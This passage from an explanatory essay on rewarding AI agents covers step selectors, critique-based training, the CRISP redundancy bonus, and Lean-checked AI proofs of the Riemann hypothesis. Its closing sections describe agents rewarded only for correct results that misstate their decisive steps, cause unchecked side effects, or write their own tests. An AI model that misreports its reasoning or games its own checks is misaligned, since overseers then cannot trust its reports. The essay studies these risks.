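None of these selectors had to judge an unfinished task, and the one that wrote critiques had an answer key containing the reference actions and grading criteria. Zeng and colleagues found that without this key, the trained agents' success rate on customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 percentage points on average, and one of the three models lost most of its improvement from training. Detailed instructions about what counts as a mistake made less difference than the answer key.

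The benefit of written critiques is also uneven. The average gain is 8.4 points, but it falls to about 5.6 without one model that gained 27 points on an online shopping task. Still, critiques alone beat corrections alone in all eight comparisons. This is encouraging for human reviewers, who may be able to explain what is wrong with a step even if they can't produce the best alternative. But the critic in these experiments usually knew the best alternative.

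Chen and colleagues also tested a selector that needs no judgment, which picked the 30% of steps most surprising to the untrained agent. Training on those steps scored 53.2 on familiar tasks and 22.1 on new ones, far worse than training on everything. Surprise seems to be a poor guide to importance here, as it was for the experts who watched AlphaGo. GPT-4o's choices gave better results, so they were useful training material, but this doesn't show that the steps were decisive, because clear, typical examples of good work would produce the same gains.

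CRISP limits the harm from a wrong label better than most methods. A run with a wrong answer gets nothing. A run with a right answer gets full credit for it plus a bonus proportional to

K / (K + α × T)

where K is the number of steps labeled as needed, T is the number labeled as redundant, and α sets the penalty for redundancy. With α = 1, a run with six needed and four redundant steps gets 0.6. If the selector mistakes one needed step for a redundant one, the run gets 0.5, but it keeps the credit for its answer.

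The labels were useful because rewarding agents only for using fewer tools cut accuracy on one benchmark from 36.2% to 29.4%, while CRISP kept it at 35.7%. But CRISP judges whether a step was needed by the evidence it adds to the final answer, so a search that ruled out a plausible wrong answer could easily count as redundant.

### When a computer checks the whole result

Mathematics shows how well outcome feedback can work when nobody understands the steps. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which he made with the company's model Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

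Volunteers confirmed within a day that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks: that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves this exact statement, and that several independently written checking programs accept the proof. None of these checks required knowing which idea made the proof work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

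Readers have made some progress in finding where the difficulty lies. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with AI help, derives the hypothesis mainly from one inequality about prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, which it leaves unproved. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, December 2, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out a central arithmetic bound. The computer has checked the omitted parts, but people can't yet explain them.

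Using the Lean check as a reward would give all 17 million lines a single positive score, even though Alpöge says that "most is unnecessary in the end" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). An agent trained only on such checks would learn to find proofs, but it would not be rewarded for making them short or clear.

An agent rewarded only for correct results would have no reason to explain its decisive steps accurately. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and finds that the two don't correspond. The Lean check confirms the formal proof, so a reviewer who looks for the decisive step in the written one may be studying a different argument. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers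 De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof nobody can understand isn't a proof, because proofs are supposed to give people insight. Even if one rejects that definition, a correctness check measures the wrong outcome for training when the goal is insight.

Few agent tasks have anything like the Lean check, which requires someone to state exactly what counts as success before the agent starts. Experts had already written and vetted that statement for the Riemann hypothesis. Even so, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. Nobody can write a comparable statement of what makes a research plan good or a customer's treatment fair.

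A proof also has no side effects, so its steps can be strange as long as they are valid. An agent that handles refunds or runs a company's servers can do damage on the way to a good result, and checking the result won't reveal the damage unless someone included it in the check. Checking software is closer to checking a proof because a computer can run the tests. But tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and in the MONA experiment the agent wrote the tests itself.
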